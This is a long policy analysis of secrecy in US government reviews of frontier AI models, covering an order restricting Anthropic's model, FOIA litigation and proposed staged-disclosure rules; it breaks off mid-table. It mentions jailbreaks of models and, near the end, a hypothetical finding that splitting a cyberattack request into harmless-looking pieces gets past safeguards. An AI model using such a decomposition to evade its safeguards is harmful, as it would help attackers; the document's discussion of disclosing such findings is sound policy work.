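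Officials could have chosen the partners for good reasons. Anthropic described those approved on 26 June as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which is a sensible criterion for a model that finds security flaws. Publishing the names would let people check whether the partners fit that description. Power companies, banks and hospitals would, while a company with good political connections but no infrastructure would stand out. According to Protect Democracy, neither the names nor the selection criteria had become public by September. In October, ONCD refused to release its messages to developers about trusted partners.

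### What the record shows about favouritism

The best evidence that politics affected Anthropic's treatment comes from anonymous people on the administration's side. One source told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". Axios also reported that Anthropic had made matters worse by enlisting a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But these remarks could explain only why the negotiations went badly, not why officials wanted the model withdrawn. A White House official also said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated.

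A second reason to suspect unequal treatment is that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, while Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable. Both claims could be true, since GPT-5.5 might match Fable on those few flaws and be much weaker overall. Officials could settle much of this by running Amazon's technique on both models and publishing the results but not the prompts. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

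Officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for almost two weeks, which counts against the idea that they were only targeting Anthropic. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, but Anthropic had already released its model and, according to the officials, had first refused a request. Christakis allows in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or may have been misguided or disproportionate.

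In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The lack of a review makes favouritism harder to assess. A review would normally have left a record of what other departments thought of the evidence, which investigators could have compared with the record for the next model.

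So this could have been an even-handed but badly organised response to a security scare, or officials could have been harsher on a company they disliked. I'd put more weight on the first explanation if the government published the standard it applied to both companies.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

American courts limit informal pressure, at least when officials use it to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't punish anyone, but it wrote that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had the lists. After a police officer visited to ask what the distributor had done, the distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was free in theory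 to ignore the letters. The publishers who sued could prove their case because the threats were in writing.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, holding that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone else's speech. At that stage the court had to assume the NRA's account of the conversation was true. A plaintiff who knew only that an insurer had dropped it after meeting a regulator would have had much less to allege.

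In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They lost despite a record of more than 26,000 pages, including many emails from officials. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing to seek an injunction because they hadn't linked particular restrictions on their posts to particular officials' messages or shown that the same thing was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

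After *Murthy*, a plaintiff needs to know what the official said and why the company acted. In AI, the people with the strongest motive to sue often know neither. A security firm that failed to become a trusted partner doesn't know whether officials rejected it or the developer never proposed it. The developer knows, but it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. A court can order both sides to hand over documents, but usually only after the plaintiff has alleged enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

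These cases also protect speech, which a request to delay a model may not involve. A company might have a better claim if it could show that officials were punishing it for its public views. Otherwise it would probably have to argue that they had exceeded their legal powers, as the customer suing over the Anthropic order does. To make that argument, it needs to know which powers they used.

### Congress and records of contact

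Republicans in Congress were demanding this kind of record before the June events. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about AI since 2020, to find out whether officials had pressed them to make their models censor lawful speech. A Democratic committee could ask the same companies about the Trump administration on the same principle.

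Jordan's letters also weaken the argument that secrecy keeps these conversations frank. Developers already have to expect that a committee run by the other party may ask for their emails a few years later. They might be less bothered by a rule specifying in advance which contacts will become public than by that uncertainty.

Proposals from the social media dispute for recording such contacts don't fit AI models very well. In 2023 the House passed the Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act, which would have barred federal employees from using their positions to get platforms to censor lawful speech, but it didn't become law. The same year, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, drafted a model bill that would make federal officials publicly report their contacts with social media companies about users' content. Under such a rule, officials would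 have to report asking a company to delete a post, but probably not asking it to hold back a model for two weeks or drop a customer from a list.

### Whether private checks would be enough

Defenders of secrecy can argue that a security emergency leaves no time for public procedure, and that courts, inspectors and congressional committees can catch abuses without publishing anything. They are right about the emergency itself, since announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but the need for secrecy can be brief. Anthropic publicly disclosed the order, and the suspected jailbreak behind it, on the evening it switched the models off.

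Courts can read sensitive documents in private, but a request that lasts two weeks will usually be over before a judge can rule on it. The legal software company Legion sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can read internal messages and interview officials without waiting for a lawsuit. An inspector general could compare how the Commerce Department treated Anthropic and OpenAI and publish only the conclusion. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so others might hesitate to investigate a decision the White House cared about. And the request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, which have no inspector general.

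Committees have already found out a little, since Kessler's admission about the missing review came in answer to their questions. On 18 June a congressional letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), questioned Lutnick about his use of the export-control power. But both came after Anthropic had announced the order and Bloomberg had published it. A committee can't ask about a phone call it doesn't know took place, and a committee led by the president's party has little reason to look for favours to his allies.

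## What access-to-information law releases

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to see federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It has so far revealed almost nothing about the government's dealings with AI developers. In the main test case, a White House office released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, and the government then withheld another 60 pages in full. Some of its reasons for withholding material look weak, especially for the text of the voluntary framework, but only a court can overrule them, and courts take much longer to rule than officials take to review a model.

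### Protect Democracy's request

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House said it had finished the framework, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The request covered the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies taking part or invited to, as well as the terms, participants and legal authority of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It didn't cover test results, and it didn't go to NIST, where CAISI keeps its reports. We can therefore learn a lot from the case about access to rules, but only a little about access to findings.

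An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. ONCD had proposed its first FOIA regulations in March, and its *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) promised "the fullest possible disclosure of records". The science office said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the sender to paste the text into an email, according to a sworn statement from Protect Democracy (2026). The Treasury and the export-control bureau hadn't acknowledged the request by the end of August.

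Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made the agencies hand over the records by the end of the month. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases. But judges have granted them when records would soon lose their value. In 2006, for example, a judge ordered faster processing of records on the legal case for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings about it.

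The science office produced its 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026) reproduced the first page in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the conversation. Nearly everything else was redacted. On the day Marcus's article was published, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the terms companies received for joining Gold Eagle, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

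On 30 October, ONCD refused that narrower request on behalf of all four agencies. It included a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal grounds. Bot Mutiny summarised the entries.

| Withheld record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1 (classified), 3 (another law requires secrecy) and 5 (privileged government communications) |
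| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners officials had cleared, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

The index is more informative than the 132 pages. It shows that officials sent developers an average of more than two messages a week about trusted partners, starting five weeks before they finished the framework. It lists no terms for taking part in Gold Eagle, although the White House said in July that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving vulnerability reports. Perhaps nobody wrote the terms down, or they are at the Department of Homeland Security, which helped launch Gold Eagle and isn't a defendant.

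Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The discussion below therefore compares the claims with earlier cases, and a judge could see them differently.

### Whether the framework is classified

Exemption 1 applies only to records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 14409 didn't call for the framework to be classified, and in August a White House official implied that it wasn't.

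That remark doesn't settle the matter, because courts generally hold the government only to an official, documented disclosure of the same information, and this was an anonymous comment to a reporter about a document's status. Officials may also have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets an agency classify a record after someone has requested it if a senior official takes part personally and considers each document separately. A judge would want to know whether that happened, when, and what had changed since the official's remark.

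The government also has to explain its briefing for companies on 4 August. People normally need a security clearance to see classified material, so if some of the company representatives had none, either the framework wasn't classified that day or the White House broke the rules on handling it. Hendrix, who edits a technology policy publication, told the court that the publication had reported on classified programmes before, but never on an unclassified set of rules that only a few private parties could read.

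ONCD's warning of "grave damage" is also odd, because the 2009 order uses "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information and "serious damage" for secret information. The wording may just be careless, but a court would need to know which level officials had chosen.

National security is ONCD's best argument for withholding the framework, because judges usually defer to the government about what would harm it. But the argument better supports redacting parts of the text than withholding all seven pages, because FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A judge could read a document this short in private and decide which sentences are dangerous.

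The claim under Exemption 3 looks weaker. This exemption covers records that another statute keeps secret, and the Department of Justice maintains a list of the statutes that courts have accepted. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers threat information that companies share with the government. But officials wrote the framework and shared it with the companies. A procedure for reviewing models also isn't obviously threat information. The act would apply much more clearly to a developer's report of a vulnerability, and it would still protect reports made while it was in force even if Congress let it lapse.

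### Whether a document shown to companies is still internal

Exemption 5 protects letters and memos within or between agencies that the government could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It covers officials' deliberations, lawyers' advice and communications with the president. It is the exemption most directly concerned with candour.

The leading case on who counts as an insider is *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association*. The Interior Department had exchanged documents with Native American tribes during state and federal proceedings to allocate water, and an association of other water users asked to see them. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* pointed out that lower courts had often let agencies protect documents written by outside consultants, and argued that the tribes, with whom the government has a special relationship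 of trust, should get similar treatment. Souter (2001), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this argument because a consultant works for the agency and has no stake of its own in the outcome, whereas the tribes were arguing for water that other people also wanted.

AI developers resemble the tribes much more than the consultants. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, which would affect when they could release products and their competitive position. Under *Klamath*, their comments shouldn't count as internal government documents, and neither should a developer's objections to a test result or a report that CAISI has sent to the developer. CAISI could still withhold its earlier drafts and its staff's arguments about what to report.

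The framework is a slightly harder case because officials wrote it. They can argue that they kept control of the text because they let nobody copy it. But the privilege exists to let officials discuss ideas freely among themselves, and by 4 August they were presenting the text to outsiders who had a financial interest.

Accounts differ on whether the framework was finished by then. The White House said it was complete, while Forlini reported that the companies had come to review the "current draft". Neither account gives ONCD much basis for withholding the text, because if it was a draft, officials had shown it to interested outsiders, which is the problem in *Klamath*, and if it was final, it was no longer deliberation.

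### Final rules as working law

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, an agency can't withhold its final rules as deliberation. The National Labor Relations Board handles complaints about unfair treatment of workers and unions. Sears, a retailer, wanted memos in which the Board's general counsel had decided whether to pursue cases. The court ordered the release of memos that closed a case, because they were the agency's final opinions. It let the agency withhold memos that told staff to start a case, because they were part of the lawyers' preparation for litigation. Sears had invoked one purpose of FOIA, which is to prevent "secret law", meaning rules that an agency applies to people who can't read them.

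The framework tells officials which models to review, for how long and with what precautions. If they apply it to one model after another, it is their settled policy even though a developer may decline to take part, and that should be enough to make it law under *Sears*. The government's best reply is that a voluntary framework isn't law. *Sears* involved an agency with real power to prosecute, and a judge might think the difference matters.

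A decision about a single model could also be working law. When officials tell a developer that its model isn't covered, or that it may now release the model to everyone, they close a matter, much as the labour board's general counsel did in *Sears*. A decision that a model is covered opens a review rather than preparing for a lawsuit, so the reason for withholding the second kind of memo in *Sears* wouldn't apply.

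ONCD could also argue under Exemption 5 that the privilege for presidential communications protects the framework, since that privilege can cover final documents as well as drafts. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected this argument for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the executive branch. Showing a document to technology companies goes further than distributing it to officials. However, another judge in the same court could disagree, and the framework may be more closely connected with the president than it appears.

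The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft executive order. It dates from nine days before President Trump signed the final version, and it includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and lawyers' advice. Strangely, the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, neither of which yet existed. Either the agencies never wrote down a final statement of that authority or their search didn't find it.

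Since 2016, even when an exemption fits, an agency has had to show that it can foresee real harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids the release. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2021 that an agency can't meet this test just by saying that officials would become less frank. It has to connect the harm to the particular records. ONCD could probably do that for an official's doubts about a proposed rule, but it would have difficulty doing so for the rule that officials adopted and took to a meeting with industry.

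### Customer lists and other business secrets

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone outside it. The Supreme Court strengthened this exemption considerably in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop took in food stamps. Courts had often required proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when a company customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

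AI developers will often meet this standard. They keep design documents, details of unreleased models and many customers' names private, and Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality terms. ONCD's claim about developers' confidential customer lists is therefore reasonable, and stronger than anything it has said about the framework.

But Exemption 4 doesn't cover information that the government itself creates. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release records of its emergency loans to banks, partly because the decision to make a loan was the Federal Reserve's own information, even though a bank had applied for the loan. A requester could argue that a developer's list of proposed partners is the developer's information, while the list officials approved is the government's. ONCD would answer that publishing the approved list would reveal part of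 the proposed one. Both arguments are reasonable, but the requester's is much stronger for any reasons officials gave for turning an organisation down, since those can't have come from a customer list.

One of the 28 messages is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Secretary Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowing selected institutions to use Mythos 5. Reporters obtained that letter soon afterwards, but Hendrix says the roughly 100 names were in a separate, unpublished annex. If this is the same letter, ONCD has withheld in full a document whose main text is partly known, when it could have released the letter and withheld only the annex. The government can usually still claim an exemption after a leak, but it would be hard to believe that no part of this letter could be released.

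### Test reports and joint research

Nobody in this case requested CAISI's reports to developers, which are the core of government feedback. On the reasoning so far, they look surprisingly easy to obtain. A report sent to a developer isn't internal, so Exemption 5 wouldn't protect it. CAISI produces the findings itself, so Exemption 4 would cover only the parts that reveal something the developer supplied. A developer could argue that any score for an unreleased model reveals a feature of its secret product, but that argument weakens once customers can test the model themselves.

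A law on technology transfer could close this gap. It allows a federal laboratory to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which the laboratory and a company both contribute to a research project. Confidential information from the company stays protected. The laboratory may also protect the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. In effect, CAISI can treat its own finding as if it were the developer's confidential information. A finding from May 2026 could remain private until May 2031, when hardly anyone would still be using the model.

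Whether this law covers CAISI's tests depends on agreements that the public can't read. NIST used cooperative research agreements for the large AI safety consortium it set up in 2024. Its arrangements with individual developers have more general titles, such as agreements and memoranda, and cover both testing and research. The law defines a cooperative research agreement by what each side contributes, whatever its title. Work on a new testing method with Microsoft's engineers would fit the definition fairly well. An official check of a finished model for the government's own purposes would fit less well, though CAISI and the developer could write an agreement that covers both kinds of work.

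The protection is also optional. Under the law, a laboratory "may" protect joint results, so CAISI could agree with developers to publish some of them sooner. Requesting the agreements would be the simplest way to find out what it has agreed to. Their general terms are unlikely to contain a trade secret, and a requester would at least learn from them which law is at issue.

The NSA has even broader protection. A 1959 law exempts information about its functions and activities from disclosure, classified or not, and courts have interpreted the law broadly. Executive Order 14409 therefore leaves decisions about coverage to one of the agencies least exposed to FOIA.

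### The British and European laws

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI because the institute is part of a government department. Anyone can make a request, and the department normally has 20 working days to respond. It can refuse to release information that a developer gave it in confidence, or that came from the intelligence agencies. But to withhold UK AISI's own findings on commercial or national security grounds, or because officials need to give frank advice, the department must show that the public interest favours secrecy. US law has no such general balancing test.

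That would let a requester argue, for example, that patients' safety outweighs a developer's embarrassment about a repaired flaw. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying for a lawyer, and can then appeal to a tribunal. The act also exempts information from ongoing research that the authority intends to publish, if early release would cause harm. UK AISI could use this exemption to protect a test in progress, but it would be harder to use for a finished evaluation that UK AISI had decided not to publish.

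The EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to the Commission's documents, including those of the AI Office. The Commission must reply within 15 working days, but it can extend that deadline. It must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in it.

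What the AI Office has to release will depend largely on which earlier cases its files resemble. In cartel cases, the EU's courts have let the Commission presume that a whole investigation file is confidential without checking it page by page. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a company's clinical trial report with some redactions, and rejected the company's argument that the agency should have presumed the entire report confidential. A Model Report is much more like the clinical report, since it also argues that a product is safe, while the AI Office's correspondence about a possible fine is more like the cartel file. The AI Act's confidentiality rules will make the Commission more inclined to withhold both.

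### What a requester could expect to get

An American requester with a good lawyer would have a reasonable chance of obtaining some kinds of feedback and almost no chance with others.

| Kind of feedback | Likely result under FOIA | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| General rules and criteria | Most of the text, with thresholds and technical details removed | Classification |
| Decisions about coverage | Little or nothing from the NSA, and perhaps a bare decision from another agency's files | The 1959 law and classification |
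| Test results | Some scores for models already on sale, but few methods or details | Joint-research protection and business secrets |
| Recommended fixes | Nothing useful while a flaw is open, and perhaps a redacted report later | Security and joint-research protection |
| Requests and orders about release | Formal letters and some emails, but probably not the names of customers | Business secrets, and the lack of a written record |

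The government's requests to companies about release are easier to obtain under FOIA than they might seem, because a letter telling a company what to do is neither an internal document nor the company's own information. But FOIA covers only records, so a requester could learn about a phone call, such as the one to Anthropic on 12 June, only if someone took notes or mentioned it in an email. The act also doesn't apply to the president's closest staff or the National Security Council. It does cover ONCD and the science office, which count as agencies, but a White House that wanted to avoid FOIA could have exempt staff make the call instead.

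Delay is the other problem. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published in September 2026, Adam Marshall calls the act "broken". The government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Even with experienced lawyers and a lawsuit, Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for a complete refusal. The government's limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, so someone who requested the records on the day the press reported those limits would still have been waiting for a first reply when OpenAI released the model to everyone.

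## What a workable disclosure rule would contain

A workable disclosure rule would settle in advance what officials publish about a model and when, so that nobody has to sue for the information after a newer model has replaced it. The main compromise between openness and secrecy is to disclose in stages. Officials would publish their general rules at once, publish a summary of each finding after the developer has had time to fix the fault, and show the dangerous details only to people they have cleared. None of the main bills Congress considered in 2026 would create a complete rule of this kind for the government's own findings, but together they contain many of the parts.

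### The case for disclosure in stages

Jake Taylor and De Mooy have each proposed a version of this idea. Taylor would add a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones, and De Mooy would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping some technical detail classified. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also takes this approach. It would give the public a summary and a redacted report, and let officials read the full report.

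The best argument for disclosing feedback in stages is that supporters of openness and supporters of secrecy are often worried about different documents, or about the same document at different times. A jailbreak is most dangerous before the developer fixes it, but customers still need to know about it afterwards. Frankness matters most in drafts and phone calls, which customers have little use for. If officials make a single decision about a whole file, they will tend to keep all of it as secret as its most dangerous page needs to be.

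Staging also gives the developer a deadline. Software security researchers settled on this approach after years of argument. Some companies ignored private reports of flaws, so some researchers published working attacks to force a repair, which also helped criminals. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher sets a publication date when reporting the flaw to the company. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a default of 45 days, whether or not the company had a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given companies 90 days since it started in 2014. In 2021 it began waiting another 30 days before publishing the technical details of flaws fixed within the 90 days, so that users could install the update.

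This timetable needs changes for AI models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so the technique can still be dangerous after the first company fixes its product. Officials would have to warn the other developers and keep the technique private until it stopped working on the leading models. It may never stop working on open-weight models. But a short account of what went wrong is much less useful to an attacker, so officials could publish that on roughly the same schedule as for software.

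### Who would see what

The table sets out one version of the rule for the five kinds of government feedback. Having set periods matters more than their exact length, which officials could adjust with experience.

| Kind of feedback | What the public sees | When | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules and criteria | The text, without classified thresholds or test questions | When officials adopt it | Cleared reviewers and congressional committees see all of it |
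| Decisions about coverage | The model, the decision and a short reason | When the developer releases the model | Committees see the full reasons |
| Test results | Scores, test conditions and the version tested | At release, or 45 days after the test if that is later | Accredited researchers see the methods, and cleared reviewers see the questions |
| Recommended fixes | The type of fault, how serious it was and whether the fix worked | 15 days after the fix, or 90 days after the report if there is no fix | Cleared reviewers see the technique at once, and accredited researchers see it later |
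| Requests and orders about release | Who asked for what, why and for how long | Within seven days | Committees get the document within three days |

Drafts, records of internal disagreements and routine messages would stay private, for the reasons the Federal Reserve's experience suggests. Officials would still have to preserve them so that an inspector or a committee investigating an accident could read them.

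Some models never reach the market, so the rule needs a separate publication date for them. Officials could publish a finding after 90 days if it concerns a risk to outsiders and the developer uses the model internally.

Accredited researchers would be academics and independent testers who have no financial ties to the developer and agree to protect what they read. They also need permission to test the product themselves. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) recommended a "safe harbor", meaning a promise not to punish researchers for testing a model in good faith. Under its proposal, developers would explain what counts as good faith, justify any action against a researcher and offer an appeal. Without this protection, a researcher who tried to check an official finding could lose access to the model for breaking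 the developer's terms of service.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would give qualified experts access to unreleased models in a secure NSA facility. The NSA would set the terms, including "limitations on researcher publication to the extent necessary" to protect classified or proprietary information. Restricting publication only as far as necessary is sensible, but nearly everything about an unreleased model is arguably proprietary, so the protection for proprietary information should narrow once the model is on sale.

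### What the bills would publish

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover companies that over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the assessor would report on how well the company manages catastrophic risks. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy and a "high-level summary" of the findings.

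That is more than any American developer now has to publish about an outside assessment, but it isn't government feedback. The bill doesn't require CAISI or the NSA to publish what they find when they test a model. It also exempts the assessors' reports and supporting materials from FOIA once the Commerce Department has them, so readers couldn't request them to see what the company redacted.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would leave out many faults that customers care about. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An assessor might never mention flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent, which let an attacker impersonate one user at a time.

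The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements that developers disclose test results about catastrophic risks. California, for example, probably couldn't require a developer to publish what CAISI had told it about such a risk. If Congress adopts this provision without requiring government findings to be published, states won't be able to fill the gap.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) deals more directly with the government's own tests, because it would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced the bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, on 25 June. The "Optional publication" clause in a 16 June draft lets the centre's director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". But the centre would need a developer's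 consent to publish information it got from that developer, and the bill exempts that information from FOIA.

In practice, that would change little for CAISI. It could write freely about open-weight Chinese models, but a developer could argue that a report on its unreleased model reveals information the developer supplied. Two amendments would change this. One would replace the director's option to publish with a duty to do so by a fixed date, and the other would make clear that a test result belongs to the government even if the developer supplied the model.

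The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act also leans towards confidentiality. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced it with two colleagues in February (U.S. Senate, *S. 3952*, 2026). According to a PolicyRisk summary, it would create a voluntary testing programme in which confidential submissions would be visible only to the contributor and the testing institute, and exempt from FOIA.

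Cantwell went further in principles she published in October. Government and third-party testers would test advanced models continuously, and developers would have to publicly disclose potential risks and what they were doing about them. The developer would again be the one to inform the public. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles, which have no legislative text yet. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and her party won the Senate in the November midterms, so she could return as the committee's chair in January and try to turn the principles into a bill.

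The FRONTIER Act has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced, which gives their sponsors a chance to add what is missing.

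### Who decides on redactions

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company redacts its own assessment, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or privacy. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, they can ask an under secretary at the Commerce Department to review it. The under secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private.

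This is a good start, but customers and journalists can't ask for a review. The under secretary also works for the Commerce Secretary, who may have his own reasons to withhold a passage. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary was negotiating with Anthropic over the same models an assessor would have examined. The bill also doesn't require the under secretary to publish the decision.

An independent panel would be better placed to decide what to redact. Its members would need security clearances and no ties to the developer or the agency that ran the test. A developer or official who wanted to redact a passage would have to explain in writing what harm publishing it would cause and when they expected that harm to end. The panel would then approve the redaction until that date or reject it. Outsiders could challenge a redaction using the published description, without seeing the hidden text.

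The United States already has an interagency panel that can overrule an agency's refusal to declassify a record. Its cases have often taken years, which would be too slow for AI models that companies replace within months. A panel for AI findings would therefore need a deadline of about a week. If it missed the deadline, officials would publish the report with the disputed passages hidden so that the dispute didn't delay the rest, and the panel would rule on those passages later.

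Warner's bill includes a possible model for choosing the members. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board whose members hold top secret clearances, publicly disclose relevant financial and employment ties, and withdraw from decisions that would benefit them or their employer. But the board would set tests and best practices, not rule on redactions. It would also have seats for experts who work for developers, and those experts shouldn't judge what the public learns about their competitors.

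### The developer's reply

A developer should be able to answer a finding on the page where it is published, because testers make mistakes and readers should see both accounts together. Officials would send the developer the draft summary a week before publication. The reply could be as long as the summary, and the testers could add a short response if the reply got a fact wrong. The developer couldn't postpone publication by failing to reply.

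The FRONTIER Act sets a good timetable for replies. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will fix any problems, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate. The opinion goes to the developer and then to the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. A reader could learn from the redacted report that a safeguard was weak and never find out whether the assessor thought the fixes were adequate.

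A developer might also misdescribe the finding elsewhere, as many drug companies did when they announced the FDA's criticisms. In the reports that developers must publish about new models, the bill forbids them to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the required subjects. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Developers face the same maximum if they misrepresent or omit something important when telling the Commerce Department about an assessment.

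These provisions wouldn't clearly cover a blog post or a remark to investors. So if a developer misstated a finding in public, the testers would publish a correction within five working days, quoting the passage of their report that contradicted it. A developer that discussed part of a confidential report would give up confidentiality for that part, except for details that would help an attacker. Corrections would work even under a voluntary scheme with no power to fine anyone, because most companies would probably rather be accurate than have a government agency correct them.

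### Money and independence

CAISI's $10 million a year is probably too little for much more testing and a regular publication schedule. The draft AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The Great American AI Act, an earlier and longer draft from some of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed $100 million a year for three years, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). That annual sum would be somewhat more than Britain spends on UK AISI. Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorised.

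Writing and checking the summaries would take a small part of such a budget. Suppose CAISI completed 40 evaluations a year, and each took three weeks of one person's time to summarise, discuss with the developer and send through the redaction panel. That is 120 weeks of work a year, or between two and three full-time staff. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost less than $1 million a year. The panel would add to this, but testing would still be by far the largest expense.

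Independence is harder to provide. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department appoints the centre's director, who decides whether to publish. Because publication is optional, a White House that disliked a finding could pressure the director to withhold it without being detected. If the law set a publication date, the director would have to break the law to withhold the finding, and a committee would notice the missing report. The centre should also receive several years of funding at a time, so that officials couldn't easily punish it for an unwelcome finding by cutting next year's budget.

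Private assessors have a different problem, because the developers they assess choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly study of assessors' independence by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, supports the study as a lesson learned from finance. A study can expose the problem, but a developer that dislikes one assessor can still look for a more lenient one. Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, which is a good reason to publish their findings as well as the assessors'.

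### One finding from report to publication

Suppose CAISI is testing an American model already on sale. On 1 March 2027, its testers find that a user can get help planning a cyberattack by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The method gets past the safeguards in 18 of 60 attempts (30%).

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | CAISI sends the developer a full report and gives cleared reviewers a copy |
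| 14 | 15 March | The developer explains in writing how it will fix the problem |
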